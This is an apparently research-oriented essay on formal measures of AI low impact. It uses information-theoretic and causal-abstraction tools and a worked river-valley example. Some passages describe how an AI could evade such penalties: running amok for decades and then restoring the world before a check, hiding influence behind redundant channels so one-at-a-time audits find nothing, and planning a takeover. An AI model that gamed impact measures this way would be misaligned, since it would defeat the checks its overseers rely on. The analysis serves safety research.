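Armstrong's 2012 post *The mathematics of reduced impact* suggests another definition of low impact. Knowing whether somebody built the AI should help a forecaster predict the future less than everything else the forecaster knows. Information theory measures how much one fact reveals about another, so it is a natural place to look for a formula.

The entropy of a variable is the average uncertainty about it, in bits:

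H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certainty has an entropy of zero. Mutual information is the average amount by which learning X reduces the entropy of Y:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X).

Suppose a coin toss decides whether the program in the valley runs. The river is then low in 25% of months, which gives an entropy of 0.811 bits. Once an inspector learns whether the program ran, the remaining entropy is 0.881 bits if it did and 0.722 bits if it didn't, an average of 0.802. The mutual information is 0.0097 bits. (This is the Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.0067 nats in different units, because the two formulas agree when both causes are equally likely.)

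In the earlier example, thin snow upstream gives a 40% chance of a low river with the program off and 60% with it on, and deep snow rules out a low river. Knowing whether the snow is thin or deep reduces the entropy by 0.311 bits, about 32 times as much as knowing whether the program ran, so the program has a low impact by Armstrong's standard.

### A cause that almost always happens

The coin toss is essential to this result. Armstrong and Levinstein's wire lets the start signal through almost every time, and mutual information can never exceed the entropy of either variable. If the wire blocks one signal in a thousand, then

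H(X) = 0.001 log₂(1/0.001) + 0.999 log₂(1/0.999) = 0.0114 bits.

| Mutual information in bits | Coin toss decides | Wire blocks 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Gate program and river | 0.0097 | 0.000037 |
| System that transforms the world beyond doubt | 1 | 0.0114 |

A system that transforms the world therefore scores barely more with the wire than the gate program does with the coin. At μ = 100, the penalty for the transformation is about 1.1 points, while the task can earn up to 1,000.

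A designer could compensate by raising μ to about 88,000, and the gate program would still lose only about 3 points. But if an engineer then installed a better wire that failed once in a million attempts, the maximum penalty would fall from 1,000 points to about 2. Mutual information also has the same maximum for every plan that reveals the system's presence, so a harmless but unmistakable trace scores as high as a catastrophe.

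*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Schamberg, Xie and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the same problem with the example of a lottery. Winning has a large effect on a person's monthly spending, but the mutual information between winning and spending is almost zero because hardly anyone wins. Mutual information measures the lottery's effect on the population, while the difference in average spending measures the effect of a win.

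Their remedy is a separate score for each value of the cause. The specific total effect of x is

STE(x → Y) = KL( P(Y | do(x)) ‖ Σ p(x′) P(Y | do(x′)) ),

where the sum describes what happens if X takes its value naturally. For a lottery win, this compares winners' spending with everybody's spending.

When the remedy is applied to the wire, the rare event becomes the absence of the AI. "Naturally" describes a world in which the AI almost certainly runs, so forcing it to run changes very little. For the system that transforms the world, the specific effect of "on" is log₂(1/0.999), or 0.0014 bits, and that of "off" is log₂(1/0.001), or 10 bits. A penalty therefore has to use the score for "off", which is 0.037 bits in the valley. Unlike the plain Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two worlds, this score cannot be infinite as long as the wire sometimes fails.

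Schamberg and colleagues considered a simpler score, the change in entropy, and rejected it. In their example, an outcome has probability 0.2 overall and 0.8 under one value of the cause. Both distributions have the same entropy, so the simpler score is zero even though the specific effect is 1.2 bits. They also warn that scores for rare values are hard to estimate, which is a serious limitation here because the wire rarely fails.

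### Actual and potential influence

Another way out is to ignore how often the cause occurs. Gao, Kannan and colleagues (2016), in *Conditional Dependence via Shannon Capacity*, imagine a city with very few smokers in which smoking always leads to lung cancer. The factual influence of smoking on cancer in that city is small, but its potential influence is very large. Mutual information measures the first. To measure the second, they use Shannon capacity, the largest mutual information that any distribution over the cause can produce:

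C = max over q(x) of I_q(X; Y).

However reliable the wire is, the capacity is about 0.0097 bits for the gate program and 1 bit for the system that transforms the world. The designers chose the wire's failure rate for their own convenience, so it should not affect the size of the AI's impact. Capacity is therefore the better penalty, although it still cannot distinguish between plans that reveal the AI with certainty.

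A simpler option is to treat every value of the cause as equally likely. *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (2026) builds on this quantity, called effective information, which depends only on the mechanism that connects cause and effect and on how the causes are listed. Suppose "off" is split into three entries (nobody built the program, its signal failed, or it runs and does nothing), all of which leave the river unchanged. The weight of "on" then falls from one half to one quarter, and the program's score drops from 0.0097 to 0.0074 bits. Capacity stays the same because Gao and colleagues require that a repeated entry make no difference.

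### From observing to intervening

Mutual information also doesn't show which variable affects the other. *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026) points out that it is symmetric and can be positive merely because two variables have a common cause. In the valley's records, operators run the program mainly in dry months, and the mutual information between the program and the river is 0.079 bits, about eight times the figure when a coin toss decides whether the program runs.

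Ay and Polani's information flow corrects this by replacing observed probabilities with interventional ones:

I(X → Y) = Σ p(x) Σ P(y | do(x)) log₂ [ P(y | do(x)) / Σ p(x′) P(y | do(x′)) ].

In the valley, this again gives 0.0097 bits. Schamberg and colleagues prove that information flow is the average of their specific total effects, weighted by how often each value of the cause occurs. It therefore removes confounding but is just as small for a cause that almost always happens.

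Researchers who study series of events often use transfer entropy instead, which is the information that the past of X gives about the present of Y beyond what Y's own past gives. Because it measures prediction, it can fail to detect an influence that is perfectly predictable.

In Ay and Polani's counterexample, two variables copy each other. Suppose two gates on a canal each take the position that the other had a minute earlier. Gate B's position now is the same as gate A's a minute ago, which was the same as gate B's two minutes ago. B's past therefore predicts its present perfectly, so the transfer entropy from A to B is zero, even though A completely determines B.

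Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying Causal Influences*, call this example somewhat unfair, because no amount of observation could distinguish it from two gates that don't affect each other. They add a small chance of error to each copy, which makes the real connections detectable in the data. With a 1% error rate, transfer entropy is 0.06 bits, while the mutual information between A's previous position and B's present one is 0.92 bits. As the error rate approaches zero, so does transfer entropy, while the mutual information approaches 1 bit.

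An agent whose actions were predictable from the river's history would also have zero transfer entropy, however firmly it controlled the river. Directed information, a related measure, has the same weakness because it also conditions on the past of Y, but it is more useful for separating influence from feedback. According to the survey *Directed Information* (2026), the mutual information between two series is the sum of the directed information in each direction, and the directed information from Y back to X equals the average gap between observing X and intervening on it.

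### Cutting an arrow

Janzing and colleagues start from a diagram in which arrows connect each variable to its direct effects. They propose five requirements, or postulates, for the strength of an arrow or a set of arrows:

- If a set of arrows has zero strength, the diagram without them must still be consistent with the statistical dependences in the data.
- If the whole diagram is X → Y, the strength of the arrow is I(X; Y).
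- The strength of X → Y depends only on how Y responds to its direct causes and on the joint distribution of those causes.
- The strength of X → Y is at least the mutual information between X and Y when the other direct causes of Y are known.
- If a set of arrows has zero strength, so does every smaller set within it.

To measure an arrow, they cut it and feed the loose end with random values. These have the same overall distribution as X but no connection to anything else. Causal strength is the divergence between the original distribution and the one after the cut:

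strength = KL(P ‖ P_cut).

Their example is a vaccine that often fails in elderly people, who are the most eager to get it. Cutting the arrow from vaccination to infection amounts to handing out the same number of doses at random.

In the valley, cutting the arrow from the program to the river means a fair coin toss determines how the gates operate, whatever the weather. The chance of a low river becomes 0.40 in every dry month and 0.10 in every wet one. Before the cut, it was 0.45 or 0.35 in dry months and 0.15 or 0.05 in wet ones, depending on the program. The average divergence over the four combinations of program and weather, weighted by how often each occurs, is 0.015 bits.

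| Measure for the valley's records | Bits |
|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.079 |
| Mutual information when the weather is known | 0.0098 |
| Information flow | 0.0097 |
| Causal strength | 0.015 |

Causal strength is higher than information flow because the comparison also registers the match between the program and the weather, which the cut destroys.

The second postulate brings the problem of the near-certain cause back into the measure. In the wire example, with a single arrow from X to the world, causal strength is at most 0.0114 bits. Janzing and colleagues prefer mutual information to capacity because data on rare values is scarce. That choice suits a scientist describing how a system usually behaves, but an impact penalty depends on the comparison with a rare event.

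Unlike mutual information, causal strength adds up over separate effects. If a fair coin determines a thousand variables, the mutual information between the coin and all of them is only 1 bit, because together they reveal just the coin's outcome, but the causal strength of the thousand arrows from the coin to the variables is 1,000 bits. A plan that changes many things therefore scores higher than a plan that changes only one.

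Redundancy has the opposite effect. Suppose an AI sends the same command through eleven channels and a machine acts on the majority signal. Cutting any five channels changes nothing, so those five arrows have zero strength, but cutting all eleven removes the AI's control. Each channel measured alone also has zero strength, so an auditor who tested them one at a time would find no influence.

Researchers still use the measure. *Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains* (2026), for example, applies it to models of social surveys. But Janzing and colleagues don't insist on their postulates, and accept that the right measure may depend on its purpose. *A fine-grained look at causal effects in causal spaces* (2025) notes that even ordinary statistical dependence has no single accepted scale, although independence has a universal definition.

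### When the average effect is zero

The measures differ most on the exclusive-or. Suppose an alarm sounds if exactly one of two switches is on. A program sets one switch, and a fair coin sets the other. The alarm sounds half the time whatever the program does, so the program's average effect and information flow are both zero. But for each position of the coin's switch, the program's setting determines whether the alarm sounds. If the program also picks its setting at random, its causal strength is 1 bit, the highest possible for a single alarm.

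Janzing and colleagues take this as a reason to reject the average effect. A causal diagram without the program's arrow would be wrong, because anyone who can see the coin's switch can also see that the program matters.

The right size for an impact penalty depends on what the agent knows when it acts. In Christiano's hurricane model, nobody can track the other events, so a penalty of zero is better than one based on causal strength, which would penalize the AI heavily for a sneeze. But if the program can see the coin's switch before setting its own, it can sound or silence the alarm at will, so the penalty should be large.

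Calculating the effect given the agent's own information produces the right answer in both cases. The program's effect on the alarm is 0 if it cannot see the coin's switch and 1 if it can. The result also depends on which variables are recorded. If they include the coin's switch as well as the alarm, the two together reveal the program's setting, and the total variation distance rises from 0 to 1 even if the program could not see the coin's switch.

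### Control and contribution

Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2023), in *Causal Entropy and Information Gain for Measuring Causal Control*, measure how much intervening on a variable X reduces uncertainty about an outcome Y. They choose how often to set X to each value, then average the entropy of Y under those interventions. Subtracting this average from the original entropy of Y gives the causal information gain.

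In one example, warm weather and advertising both raise an ice-cream shop's sales, and warm weather also makes people wear shorts. Shorts have a mutual information of 0.56 bits with sales, compared with 0.41 for advertising. A shopkeeper who relied on these figures to increase sales would try to change what people wear rather than advertise. The causal information gain is zero for shorts and 0.41 bits for advertising.

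This is a good way to choose which variable to control, but a poor measure of impact. Like a comparison of shapes, it misses a change in the chance of a low river from 0.20 to 0.80, because the entropy is 0.722 bits both before and after. If the original program is normally off, switching it on gives a gain of −0.16 bits because the river becomes less predictable. Simoes and colleagues acknowledge that an intervention can have an effect without changing the causal entropy.

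*Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2021) separates what a variable adds from what it passes on. If train A delays train B, and B delays train C, B's intrinsic contribution is only the extra delay it adds. By this measure, a gate program that follows its operators' timetable exactly contributes nothing to the river's level, even though switching it off would change the level. An auditor might use that result to divide responsibility between the program and its operators. But if the measure were used as a penalty, an AI that faithfully carried out a disastrous order would receive no penalty.

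### Undetectability as a statistical test

Armstrong and Levinstein also connect impact with evidence. If nobody today can tell whether some inhabitant of 19th-century London existed, that person probably had very little impact. The description of the person must leave out irrelevant precision, because nobody can tell whether Jack the Ripper had exactly 100,000 hairs on his head at a particular midnight, even though his murders left plenty of evidence.

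Statisticians would treat this as a hypothesis test. An observer examines part of the future and decides whether the start signal arrived (X) or not (¬X). The best possible success rate is still (1 + TV)/2, but the total variation distance (TV) now covers everything the observer examines, so the rate rises above the earlier 55% as the months in the valley add up.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence determines roughly how many months the observer needs. It adds up over n independent months, so Pinsker's inequality gives

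TV ≤ √(n × KL/2).

To be right 95% of the time, the observer needs a total variation of 0.90. With the smaller of the valley's two divergences, 0.0257 nats, reaching that takes at least 2 × 0.90²/0.0257 = 63 months. A normal approximation puts the actual number at about 200 months, nearly 17 years. Beyond that, by Stein's lemma, if the observer holds the false alarm rate fixed, the chance of overlooking the program falls by a factor of about ten every 90 months.

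Because an ideal observer with the full record might always detect the AI, Armstrong and Levinstein propose giving the observer only a random share ρ of the data, taken from a slice of the future such as the state of the world 50 years later. Their measure is the smallest share at which the expected value of

P(data | X) / P(data | ¬X),

or of its inverse, exceeds 10. An AI that reorganises the world leaves traces everywhere, so a small sample is enough to reveal it.

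One of the two corrections the formula needs is to replace R with 1 − R. R, the smallest share, is largest for the AI that is hardest to detect, so if a designer used it in U = u − μR, the AI would gain by leaving more traces.

The expected ratio is also a misleading criterion, because a few enormous values can dominate it. In the valley with the program on, the expected ratio grows by a factor of 1.0625 a month and passes 10 after 38 months, when the average log odds correspond to a ratio of only about 3. The distortion is worse for rare traces. Suppose the AI leaves one trace that would have had a one-in-a-million chance of appearing without the AI. Sampling about one record in 100,000 raises the expected ratio above 10, even though the sample almost never contains the trace.

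A better criterion would be an even chance that the ratio exceeds 10. The observer would then need half of all the data to find a single trace, but only about 0.07% to find one of a thousand scattered traces. This is what Armstrong and Levinstein wanted the measure to do.

Even so, the strength of the evidence that an AI ran is a poor guide to how important its effects are. If a valley floods in 1% of years anyway and running the AI makes a flood certain, then seeing a flood multiplies the odds that the AI ran by 100. A printed receipt that only the AI could have produced would prove that it ran, so the receipt would score as a larger impact than the flood.

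The test's timing leaves another gap. A commenter under *Reduced impact AI: no back channels*, an earlier post on the same approach, argued that an AI could run amok for 49 years and spend the last year restoring the world to its expected state. The same commenter suggested a second check ten years after the first, to catch biases that the AI had hidden in the world at the time of the first check, but neither check would detect harm that left no trace.

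### Shortest descriptions

In his 2012 post, Armstrong also considered how many bits it takes to describe the two distributions of future worlds. If the AI has low impact, the shortest descriptions of the two distributions should be similar in length. A short addition to a description of the world with the AI should also be enough to describe the world without it. Armstrong preferred this approach to the Kullback-Leibler divergence because it doesn't require matching individual worlds.

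The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. No algorithm can compute this length for every object. If one could, a short program could search through all possible texts, calculate the complexity of each, and print the first one with a complexity above a million bits. That program would itself be a description of the text in far fewer than a million bits, which is a contradiction.

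Compression software gives an upper limit on the length of the shortest description, but the difference between two upper limits can be far from the difference between the true lengths. *Bivariate Causal Discovery Using Rate-Distortion MDL* (2026) uses the usual substitute, minimum description length, which counts bits within a chosen class of models. This count can be computed, but the designer has to decide which regularities the models can express.

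The definition would have problems even if the lengths were known. Armstrong noted that the shortest description of the future with the AI might be the AI's own source code plus the fact that the signal arrived. He suggested requiring much shorter descriptions that discard some detail. A large change can also have a short description. If a program raises the chance of a low river from 0.20 to 0.80, "swap low and not low" is enough to turn either distribution into the other.

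### Which facts matter

To compare the AI's existence with other facts, a designer has to measure how important each fact is. Armstrong considered compressing the evidence first to remove redundancy, since one more cat video adds little to the trillions of others. But every bit that remains after compression is about equally informative, so the name of the next American president counts no more than the species of a garden plant, unless the forecaster ignores fine detail.

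He thought it more promising to check whether the AI changes the relative importance of facts. Without the AI, the next president's name matters more than the fact that some complicated pattern of lights and sounds could take control of a human mind. If a superintelligent AI plans to take over within the year, the second fact matters more. The penalty would measure the change in the importance of every fact, and the AI would have to pursue its goal using only facts that would have mattered anyway.

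Armstrong suggested making small changes to the evidence and measuring how much the forecast changes, but admitted that he had no clear way to measure importance. For a short list of facts and outcomes, mutual information can serve as a substitute. In the valley, knowing the snow gives 0.24 bits of information about the river with the program off and 0.40 bits with it on, so by this measure the program makes the snow 0.16 bits more important.

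This calculation is hard to extend to everything a forecaster knows, because the importance of each fact depends on which others are already known. If two gauges always agree, neither adds anything once the other is known. Two facts can also be useless separately but decisive together, as with the alarm switches. The number of possible combinations doubles with each additional fact.

The measure can also miss a large impact when the list of variables is short. Suppose a different program raises the chance of a low river from 0.40 to 0.60 when the snow is thin, and from 0 to 1 when it is deep. Knowing the snow depth still gives 0.24 bits of information about the river, so the penalty is zero, even though the overall chance of a low river has risen from 0.20 to 0.80.

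## Choosing the variables that describe the world

Every measure discussed so far compares two worlds using a list of recorded facts. In the valley example, the list had one or two entries, so a plan that changed neither the river nor the storms would have scored zero whatever else it did. A penalty for a powerful AI needs a list in which any harmful plan would change at least one entry.

### Twenty billion questions

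Armstrong and Levinstein propose using an enormous list of variables. They call this "twenty billion questions", after the parlour game twenty questions. Their examples are the air pressure in Dhaka, the average brightness of the South Pole at night, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. They sort continuous quantities into ranges, and each combination of answers is one cell. The AI has a low impact if every cell is about as likely with the start signal as without it.

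Each additional yes-or-no question doubles the number of cells. With 270 questions, there are about 2 × 10⁸¹ cells, more than the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe.

Nobody has to measure the answers, because the AI estimates their probabilities itself. The definitions don't have to be correct either. A designer could define the Shanghai closing numbers as the output of one particular wire. In a world without a stock exchange, that wire would carry noise or no signal, but its output could still be used to sort worlds into cells.

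Armstrong and Levinstein hope that an AI could not gain great power without changing some of the answers. They don't expect the list to restrain an AI that already controls the world, since it could set every variable to any value. The penalty has to stop the AI before it gains that control.

They don't prove that a plan that changes none of the answers is harmless. They picture the constraints as a box around the world without the AI, and hope that every world inside the box is safe. They also concede that people stop patching such an idea "when we can no longer think of reasons it is unsafe", which may be before it is safe.

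A long list of variables does not necessarily cover much of the world. Io rotates at the same speed whatever happens in Bangladesh, so including its rotation constrains almost no plan on Earth. A million thermometers in one city all respond to the same weather, so an AI that leaves the weather alone will leave nearly all their readings unchanged. A plan that poisons a single village well might not change any variable on the list.

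Naiff and Goel write the proposal in terms of features, which are functions φᵢ that assign a number to each state. One of their measures is the expected value of the largest difference in any feature between the actual state s and the baseline state s′:

D = E[ max over i of |φᵢ(s) − φᵢ(s′)| ].

Each feature now has its own constraint, so irrelevant coins no longer dilute the penalty as they do in the maximum over cells. But this formula takes absolute differences before averaging, so chaotic effects count again. Suppose ten features are 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of one another and of their values in the other world. At least one of them differs between the worlds with probability 1 − 1/2¹⁰ ≈ 0.999, whatever the AI does. Comparing each feature's average in the two worlds would avoid this. The features also need a common scale, because air pressure in pascals would otherwise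 swamp a brightness between 0 and 1.

Naiff and Goel point out that a feature can be useful even if nobody cares about it for its own sake. The moon's disappearance, for example, would be a large impact because it would affect things people do care about. They accept a feature as a stand-in if a large change in it implies a large change in something that matters. This prevents false alarms, but safety requires the reverse, that at least one feature on the list changes whenever something that matters changes a lot.

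### Variables that predict their own future

Mathematics can test a proposed list of variables but cannot supply one. A good coarse-graining should meet at least three conditions: the current values of its variables predict their future values, setting any one variable has a definite effect, and states with different effects fall in different cells.

For the first condition, the tool is lumpability, a property of Markov chains. A Markov chain is a Markov decision process without the choices, so each state has fixed probabilities of leading to each next state. Suppose somebody groups the states into cells. The chain is lumpable if, for any two cells A and B, the probability of moving into B is the same from every state in A:

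Σ over j in B of p(i → j) has the same value for all i in A.

An observer who sees only the cells can then predict the next cell as well as one who sees the exact state.

In the following example, each state combines the river's level with the direction of the wind. The entries are the probabilities of tomorrow's state.

| Today | Low, west wind | Low, east wind | Not low, west wind | Not low, east wind | Low in total |
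|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, west wind | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Low, east wind | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Not low, west wind | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Not low, east wind | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

An inspector can ignore the wind here because its direction doesn't change the probability that the river will be low. A low river stays low with probability 0.60, and a river that isn't low becomes low with probability 0.20.

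If the second variable is instead whether the reservoir is full, the same grouping can fail.

| Today | Low, full | Low, empty | Not low, full | Not low, empty | Low in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, full | 0.30 | 0 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Low, empty | 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Not low, full | 0.20 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Not low, empty | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

Now a low river stays low the next day with probability 0.30 if the reservoir is full and 0.90 if it is empty. An inspector who thinks the two are equally likely would predict 0.60. If the river is low again the next day, the reservoir is probably empty (with probability 0.75), and the chance of a third low day rises to 0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.75. The river's current level is no longer enough to predict its future, because its history matters too.

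When lumpability holds, an impact penalty needs to compare two worlds only once. If the cell probabilities are the same in both worlds today and the agent does nothing more, they will be the same on every later day. Any difference in these probabilities can only shrink or stay the same. In the wind example, a program that raises today's probability of a low river by 0.10 raises tomorrow's by 0.10 × (0.60 − 0.20) = 0.04, and the next day's by 0.016.

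Without lumpability, damage can be missing from the recorded variables at first. Suppose the river is low and a program empties the reservoir overnight without changing the river. Anyone who records only the river finds no impact, but the chance that the river stays low tomorrow has risen from 0.30 to 0.90.

A standard way to repair a failed grouping is to split any cell whose states lead to different next cells, and repeat until no such cells remain. In the reservoir example, the first split separates the low states. The other two states then lead to different cells, so they have to be separated too, which leaves each of the four states in its own cell. In the real world, the same procedure could produce a description almost as detailed as one that tracks individual atoms. When an agent can act, all the states in a cell also have to lead to the same next cell under each of its actions, which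 forces more splits.

In a comment under Armstrong's *Reversible changes* (2019), Donald Hobson proposed choosing variables by how well they predict. For a shaken box of sand, the total mass and the speed of shaking are good variables, while a scrambled code computed from one atom's position is a bad one because it soon gives no usable information about the sand. Hobson suggested comparing all the good variables with their values in a world where the robot did nothing. He thought this might avoid value judgements, but said he would not be surprised if no version of it worked.

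But predictability doesn't imply importance. In another of Hobson's examples, a rock's crystal structure today predicts its structure a year from now, yet hardly anybody cares about it. Putting every possible world into a single cell also passes the lumpability test perfectly, but it erases all the differences between those worlds.

### Interventions that mean one thing

Doctors once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease. Some trials found that diets that raised it increased the disease, and others found the opposite. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL, which promotes heart disease, and HDL, which protects against it. Two diets can therefore raise the total by the same amount but have opposite effects on the heart, depending on which type they raise. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) uses this example, which comes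 from earlier work by Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines.

Suppose each extra unit of LDL adds 0.2 percentage points to a patient's risk and each extra unit of HDL removes 0.3. Raising total cholesterol by 10 units then adds 2 points if the increase is all LDL, but removes 3 if it is all HDL. Setting total cholesterol to 210 therefore has no definite effect unless we specify how it is done. A penalty based on the total would also miss the harm from a diet that raises LDL by 10 and lowers HDL by 10, because the risk rises by 5 points while the total stays the same.

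Rubenstein and colleagues define when a summary avoids this problem. Let τ be the function that turns a detailed state into a summary, and let ω translate each allowed intervention on the detailed model into one on the summary model. There are two routes from a detailed intervention i to a prediction about the summary:

- carry out i in the detailed model, then summarise the result with τ
- translate i with ω, then carry out the translation in the summary model.

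The summary model is an exact transformation of the detailed one if the two routes give the same probability distribution for every allowed intervention:

τ(P(detailed state | do(i))) = P(summary | do(ω(i))).

Mathematicians draw the two routes as the sides of a square and say the diagram commutes. *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024) states the same requirement for models that start from probabilities instead of structural equations.

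The translation ω must meet two further conditions. Every intervention on the summary must correspond to at least one detailed intervention, so that somebody could carry it out. And if one detailed intervention does everything another does and more, their translations must be related in the same way. Rubenstein and colleagues give an example in which, without the second condition, leaving the detailed system alone corresponds to an intervention on the summary.

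Averages sometimes pass the test. Suppose two farms pump water and two gauges measure the river's level. Each unit the first farm pumps lowers the readings by 3 and 1 centimetres, and each unit the second pumps lowers both by 2, so a unit pumped by either farm lowers the two readings by a total of 4 centimetres. If the farms pump 1 and 3 units, the readings fall by 9 and 7 centimetres, an average of 8. If they pump 3 and 1, the readings fall by 11 and 5, again an average of 8. The average amount pumped is 2 units in both cases, and it determines the average drop.

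If the second farm instead lowered the gauges by 2 and 4 centimetres per unit, the first pattern would give an average drop of 11 centimetres and the second a drop of 9. "Pump 2 units on average" would then be as ambiguous as "raise total cholesterol". Rubenstein and colleagues prove that, for linear models of this kind, averaging works if every cause has the same total effect.

Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, argue that exact transformations allow too much. If two unrelated models each have fixed background variables, and the only intervention allowed is doing nothing, then each model is an exact transformation of the other, because there is only one outcome to match. Beckers and Halpern therefore require the match to hold for every setting of the background variables, and they derive ω from τ so that nobody can choose a convenient translation. They call the result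 a τ-abstraction.

Their strictest version, constructive abstraction, sorts the detailed variables into groups, possibly leaving some out, and computes each summary variable from one group. Beckers and Halpern conjectured that, under minor technical conditions, any summary that supports every possible intervention on its own variables has this form. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) presents summaries that satisfy the broader definition but are not constructive, so sorting variables into groups may not produce every valid summary.

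### Cells that separate different effects

Total cholesterol fails because it puts patients with different risks into the same cell. Krzysztof Chalupka, Frederick Eberhardt and Pietro Perona asked how to construct cells from data about a detailed cause X, such as an image, and an outcome Y, such as a viewer's response.

There are two natural ways to group the values of X. The observational partition groups x and x′ if P(Y | x) = P(Y | x′), meaning that the recorded outcomes have the same distribution for both values. The causal partition groups them if P(Y | do(x)) = P(Y | do(x′)), meaning that setting X to either value has the same effect on Y. Only the causal partition is useful for predicting interventions, but finding it directly could require an experiment on every value of X.

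Under the causal coarsening theorem, the causal partition is a coarsening of the observational one, apart from a set of exceptions of measure zero. An analyst can therefore start with the cells found from observational data and merge some of them, but almost never has to split any.

Suppose the gates in the valley have eight settings. In the records, the river is low in 11% of months under settings 1 to 3, in 39% under settings 4 to 6 and in 25% under settings 7 and 8. By the theorem, testing one setting from each group is enough. If the river is low in 20%, 30% and 20% of months in those three experiments, the analyst merges the first and last groups, so that settings 1, 2, 3, 7 and 8 form one causal cell and settings 4, 5 and 6 form the other.

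The exceptions are cases where confounding exactly hides a real difference. For example, a harmful setting that operators use only in wet months could have the same record as a harmless one used in dry months. An exact match has probability zero under a smooth distribution over models, but a near match causes the same problem when data are limited.

The theorem also depends on the choice of Y. If Y is the river, the cells separate gate settings that affect the river differently, and two settings can share a cell even if only one of them floods a school. A setting that nobody has used has no record, so the analyst cannot assign it to any observational cell.

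### When the summary is slightly wrong

Real summaries rarely pass these tests exactly. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019), by Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, extends τ-abstraction to summaries that are only roughly right. It requires a distance d between summary states. The error is the largest distance between the results of the two routes:

error = max over i and u of d( τ(result of i given u), result of ω(i) given τ′(u) ),

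where u is a setting of the background variables and τ′ translates it into the summary model. If several translations are possible, one uses the translation with the smallest error.

Suppose each unit pumped by the first farm lowers the two gauges by a total of 4 centimetres, and each unit pumped by the second lowers them by a total of 4.2. The average drop is then 2W₁ + 2.1W₂, where W₁ and W₂ are the amounts pumped. A summary model that uses only the average amount pumped might predict 2.05(W₁ + W₂). Its error is 0.05 × |W₁ − W₂|, which is at most 0.5 centimetres if neither farm can pump more than 10 units.

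Prediction error also limits what an impact measure can detect. If the predictions for the worlds with and without the program can each be wrong by 0.5 centimetres, the difference between them can be wrong by 1 centimetre, so the true impact might be zero when the measured impact is smaller than that. Averaging the error over the background variables instead of taking the worst case gives a smaller number, but it can hide a large error in rare conditions.

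Without a trustworthy detailed model, an analyst has to estimate the error from experiments. These cover only the interventions somebody tried, so the largest error found is a lower bound on the true maximum. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) gives a simple example of how a summary can fail such a check, in which changing one detailed variable while holding another fixed alters the summarised outcome in a way the summary model doesn't allow for.

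### Actions that nobody allowed for

All these guarantees apply only to a stated set of interventions. In the farm example, pumping 1,000 units from one farm and none from the other would raise the error from 0.5 to 50 centimetres. Rubenstein and colleagues stress that their examples would stop being exact if they allowed more interventions. Their average covers interventions that set the output of all the pumps together. Fixing one pump while the others vary doesn't fix the average, so that intervention has no counterpart in the summary.

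Beckers and Halpern illustrate the limit with an election. There are 99 voters in three groups of 33, and a campaign can run one, both or neither of two advertisements. People in the same group respond to the advertisements in the same way, so a summary containing only each group's total vote and the winner predicts the advertisements' effects exactly. But if somebody forces the third voter to vote in favour, there is no obvious way to describe this as an intervention on the totals. A summary that works for advertising is therefore not guaranteed to work for interventions that change individual votes, such as bribery.

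An action can also look like no intervention at all. In another of Beckers and Halpern's examples, the detailed variables are an object's mass, height and velocity, and the summary variables are its kinetic and potential energy. Changing only the mass does not restrict the energies, because they could still take any values, depending on the height and velocity. The rules therefore translate this action as doing nothing, even though doubling the mass at a given height and velocity doubles both energies. Beckers and Halpern get a valid abstraction by forbidding interventions on the mass alone.

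Overlapping variables cause a different problem, which would be common in a list of billions of variables. Beckers and Halpern describe a grid of 100 by 100 pixels, summarized by the number of black pixels in the upper half and the number in the left half. The halves share 2,500 pixels, so if all 5,000 pixels in the upper half are black, at least 2,500 in the left half are too. Nobody can set the two counts independently. A stock index and the prices of its shares are linked in the same way.

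This limitation is awkward for an impact penalty, which is meant to control actions that the designers did not foresee. The designers could restrict the agent to interventions they have already tested, but then the list of permitted actions would provide much of the control that the penalty was meant to provide.

### Orbits and a bucket of water

Even a perfect summary might describe the wrong things. Naiff and Goel repeat a thought experiment of Armstrong's in which an AI realises that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, and that this will significantly change the planets' orbits within a billion years, by an amount it can estimate. If impact is measured by the mass displaced, killing every human being would be trivial in comparison.

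The human population has a mass of about 4 × 10¹¹ kilograms, and the Earth about 6 × 10²⁴. If change is measured as mass times distance, moving the Earth one metre counts about 15 million times as much as moving every person 1,000 kilometres. The orbits also do well on the formal tests, since their future can be predicted from their current state for a long time and changing one has a definite effect. The tests can therefore rule out bad variables but can't show which of the good ones matter.

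Armstrong's *Reversible changes* makes the same point with an everyday object. A robot has to cross a shallow pool, and the quickest route involves kicking a bucket of water into it. The bucket's water has a slightly different balance of salts from the pool's. Whether the robot can undo the kick depends on why people want the water.

| What the bucket contains | What has to stay the same | Can the robot undo the kick? |
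|---|---|---|
| Ordinary water | The rough quantity | Yes, by refilling the bucket from the pool |
| Water balanced for an industrial process | The exact mix of salts | Only with a lot of work |
| Water from a late husband's last bath | That particular water | No |

Each row uses a different coarse-graining. After a kick and a refill, the world is back in its original cell if the cells are defined only by the quantity. But if they are defined by the molecules, nothing the robot does can return the world to that cell.

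The robot can't solve the problem by always avoiding the bucket. Almost any action does irreparable harm under some possible set of preferences, so an agent that avoided all such harm would do nothing. Armstrong concludes that the measure needs some information about human preferences, because only those preferences determine whether the robot may kick the bucket, must kick it or must leave it alone.

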